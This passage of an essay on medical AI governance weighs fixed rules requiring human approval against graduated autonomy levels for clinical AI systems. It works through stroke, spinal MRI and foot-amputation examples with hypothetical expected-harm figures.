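Supporters of fixed rules also doubt that anyone can score the risks. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* criticises ethical frameworks that tell clinicians to "weigh" principles against each other, because the metaphor does not explain how to reason about them. It proposes that patients help interpret an AI system's output as well as state their preferences. The same doubt applies to the deferral rule, because a company that wanted less review could choose a scale of harm that produced it. An inspector can check much more easily whether a doctor approved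 a withdrawal of treatment than whether the company's scale was sound.

But a fixed rule also needs some scoring, because somebody has to judge which decisions are irreversible, and that can depend on the patient.

### The case for graduated rules

Supporters of graduated rules want a system's authority to depend on the task and the evidence. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in November 2026, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels:

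- **A0:** the system provides information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an action, such as an order for a drug, and a human must authorise that action for that patient.
- **A3:** it acts within set limits without approval in each case.
- **A4:** it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

The most important boundary is between A2 and A3, because at A3 humans no longer approve each case. A ventilator set to stop at noon unless somebody objects would be at A3, because silence does not count as authorisation. The levels apply to a particular action in a particular workflow, so the same software could be at A3 for continuing a treatment and A1 for stopping it.

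Under this proposal, a hospital would record what the system may do, under which conditions, and the evidence that it is safe in that setting. If a condition failed, for example because a monitor became disconnected, the system would withhold the action or drop to a lower level of autonomy. Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They want independent tests of whether people agree on the levels and whether the scheme improves care.

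The AMA's position has also moved in this direction. Under AMA policy, AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*), but a separate framework from October requires AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). A system that earns this authority could presumably make some decisions that it may not make today.

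Graduated schemes can contain fixed rules. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* proposes requiring an agent to bring in a human whenever a case crosses a predefined threshold, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. The human could be a clinician, the patient or a proxy, and the hospital would record who was involved.

The paper's fictional example is a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. An agent that recommends palliative care disregards the patient's wishes, while one that gives the drugs may hasten the patient's death. Under the threshold, this case would go to a human. The threshold doesn't determine what the human should decide, but the patient could at least argue with somebody who can change the decision. Ethics committees would also review agents' decisions,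 with new tools and training to help them handle long records of the agents' reasoning.

Muyskens and colleagues go further and argue for removing a human from one task. Their example is Spine AI, a program from Singapore that measures narrowing of the spinal canal on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They would let software read these scans without a radiologist if it met three criteria:

- It is at least as accurate as human experts at the task.
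- An error poses little risk to patients.
- Patients gain a lot from faster, cheaper or more accurate readings.

Spine AI performed about as well as specialist radiologists, and spinal narrowing is not usually life-threatening. A surgeon would examine the patient and the scan before deciding whether to operate, so a misreading would lead to an unnecessary operation only if the surgeon also missed the error. With a radiologist still checking, the program cut reporting time from about ten minutes to three. Singapore performs about 67,000 such scans a year, so this would save about 7,800 hours. Removing the radiologist would save more time, and in places with few radiologists, the scan might otherwise go unread.

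The trials tested the program with a radiologist involved, so they don't show how it would perform without one. The surgeon would then be the main check on the program and might accept its measurements without looking closely. The discussion of risk focuses on unnecessary treatment, but a missed narrowing could leave someone in pain for months.

A surgeon still makes the final decision, so one objection is that this hardly counts as removing humans. Muyskens and colleagues agree that they would remove some humans from only one part of the process, but they consider this important because it challenges the assumption that nobody should ever remove humans.

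### When an irreversible decision is also urgent

Suppose a woman arrives at a small hospital with a stroke. A drug that dissolves clots could save part of her brain, but if bleeding caused the stroke, the drug could kill her. An AI system reads her brain scan, finds no bleeding and recommends the drug. An emergency doctor in the room could check the scan in two minutes, and a specialist on call could do it in 20.

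This example assumes that a wrong recommendation does 50 points of irreversible harm and each minute of delay does 0.1 points. It leaves out the reviewers' time.

| | System alone | Emergency doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Harm from errors | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Harm from delay | 0 points | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Total | 2.0 points | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |

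The emergency doctor is the best choice even though the specialist is more accurate. Both sides can accept this because a rule that requires a human decision doesn't have to require the most qualified human. A law that required a specialist would do more harm than no review at all.

The two sides disagree about what to do when the emergency doctor is busy with another patient. Her review prevents half a point of harm, so on these figures, skipping it is better if it would take more than five minutes. A graduated rule could then let a nurse give the drug on the system's recommendation, while a strict fixed rule would make the patient wait for the doctor.

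Supporters of the fixed rule can answer that five minutes is a guess, and that a small expected loss is acceptable if it means a doctor is accountable for the decision. That argument is reasonable when the wait is ten minutes, but not when it is an hour. They can also point out that UNESCO allows humans to cede control in limited contexts. A senior doctor could sign, and be accountable for, a standing order that lets the system's recommendation take effect when no doctor is free.

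The standing order would amount to A3, and it needs limits. Otherwise a hospital could sign a similar order for withdrawing ventilators and claim that a human had made the final determination. A sensible limit would allow advance authorisation only where waiting for a person would cause irreversible harm. That would cover the stroke drug and the defibrillator, but almost never the withdrawal of life support, because a patient rarely benefits from having it stopped within minutes.

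Graduated schemes that require an agent to bring in a human before any irreversible outcome have a gap here too, because their designers must also decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. The criteria for Spine AI would keep a human in the loop for the stroke patient, because a mistake could kill her. But Muyskens and colleagues also mention a trial in Hong Kong of software that looks for bleeding in the brain with no human in the loop. Their argument about unread scans suggests comparing the software with the care available, which at 3 a.m. in a small hospital may mean nobody reads the scan for an hour.

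### When the reviewer is less accurate than the system

The other difficult case is a patient with a badly infected foot. If surgeons amputate a foot they could have saved, the loss is permanent, but if they try to save one that can't be saved, the infection may kill the patient. The decision can wait a day, so there is time for review. Suppose that in 5% of cases an AI system is wrong about whether the foot can be saved, and that review by surgeons raises the error rate to 8%. The evidence on doctors who supervise AI makes this plausible.

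Among 1,000 patients, review would lead to 30 more wrong decisions. In the earlier example of the man on the ventilator, even a poor reviewer could prevent harm by vetoing withdrawal of treatment, because an extra week of treatment was the less harmful mistake. A veto doesn't help here because both mistakes can be irreversible.

Parsons and Rodman could reply that an estimate of whether the foot can be saved is not a decision to amputate. One patient might accept a high risk of death to keep the foot, while another might prefer an operation that gets him home sooner. An error rate calculated without considering these preferences would count some good decisions as mistakes. This reply is strong when surgeons depart from the system's answer because of what the patient wants, but it doesn't help when they have misjudged the blood supply.

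Supporters of graduated rules would therefore divide the task, as the Spine AI proposal does. The system would estimate the chance of saving the foot, and the surgeon and patient would decide what to do. The surgeon could question the estimate if she had information the system lacked, but would need a colleague's agreement before replacing it with her own.

Doctors already rely on blood tests that they cannot repeat themselves, and the laboratory is responsible for the results. The AMA's division of liability would allow a similar arrangement for a surgeon who objects to answering for an amputation based on an estimate that she may not freely change. The developer would be responsible for the estimate, and the surgeon for how she used it. The arrangement would fail if the vendor's contract made the hospital pay for faulty estimates.

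Some people would want a human to make the whole decision even with 30 more errors per 1,000 patients. A patient who can speak could hear both error rates and choose. Brown and Yamoah defend a right to seek human review, which a patient can decline to use. A law that imposed review on everyone would take that choice away. An unconscious patient cannot waive human review, so the case for requiring it is stronger when doctors are considering withdrawing his life support.
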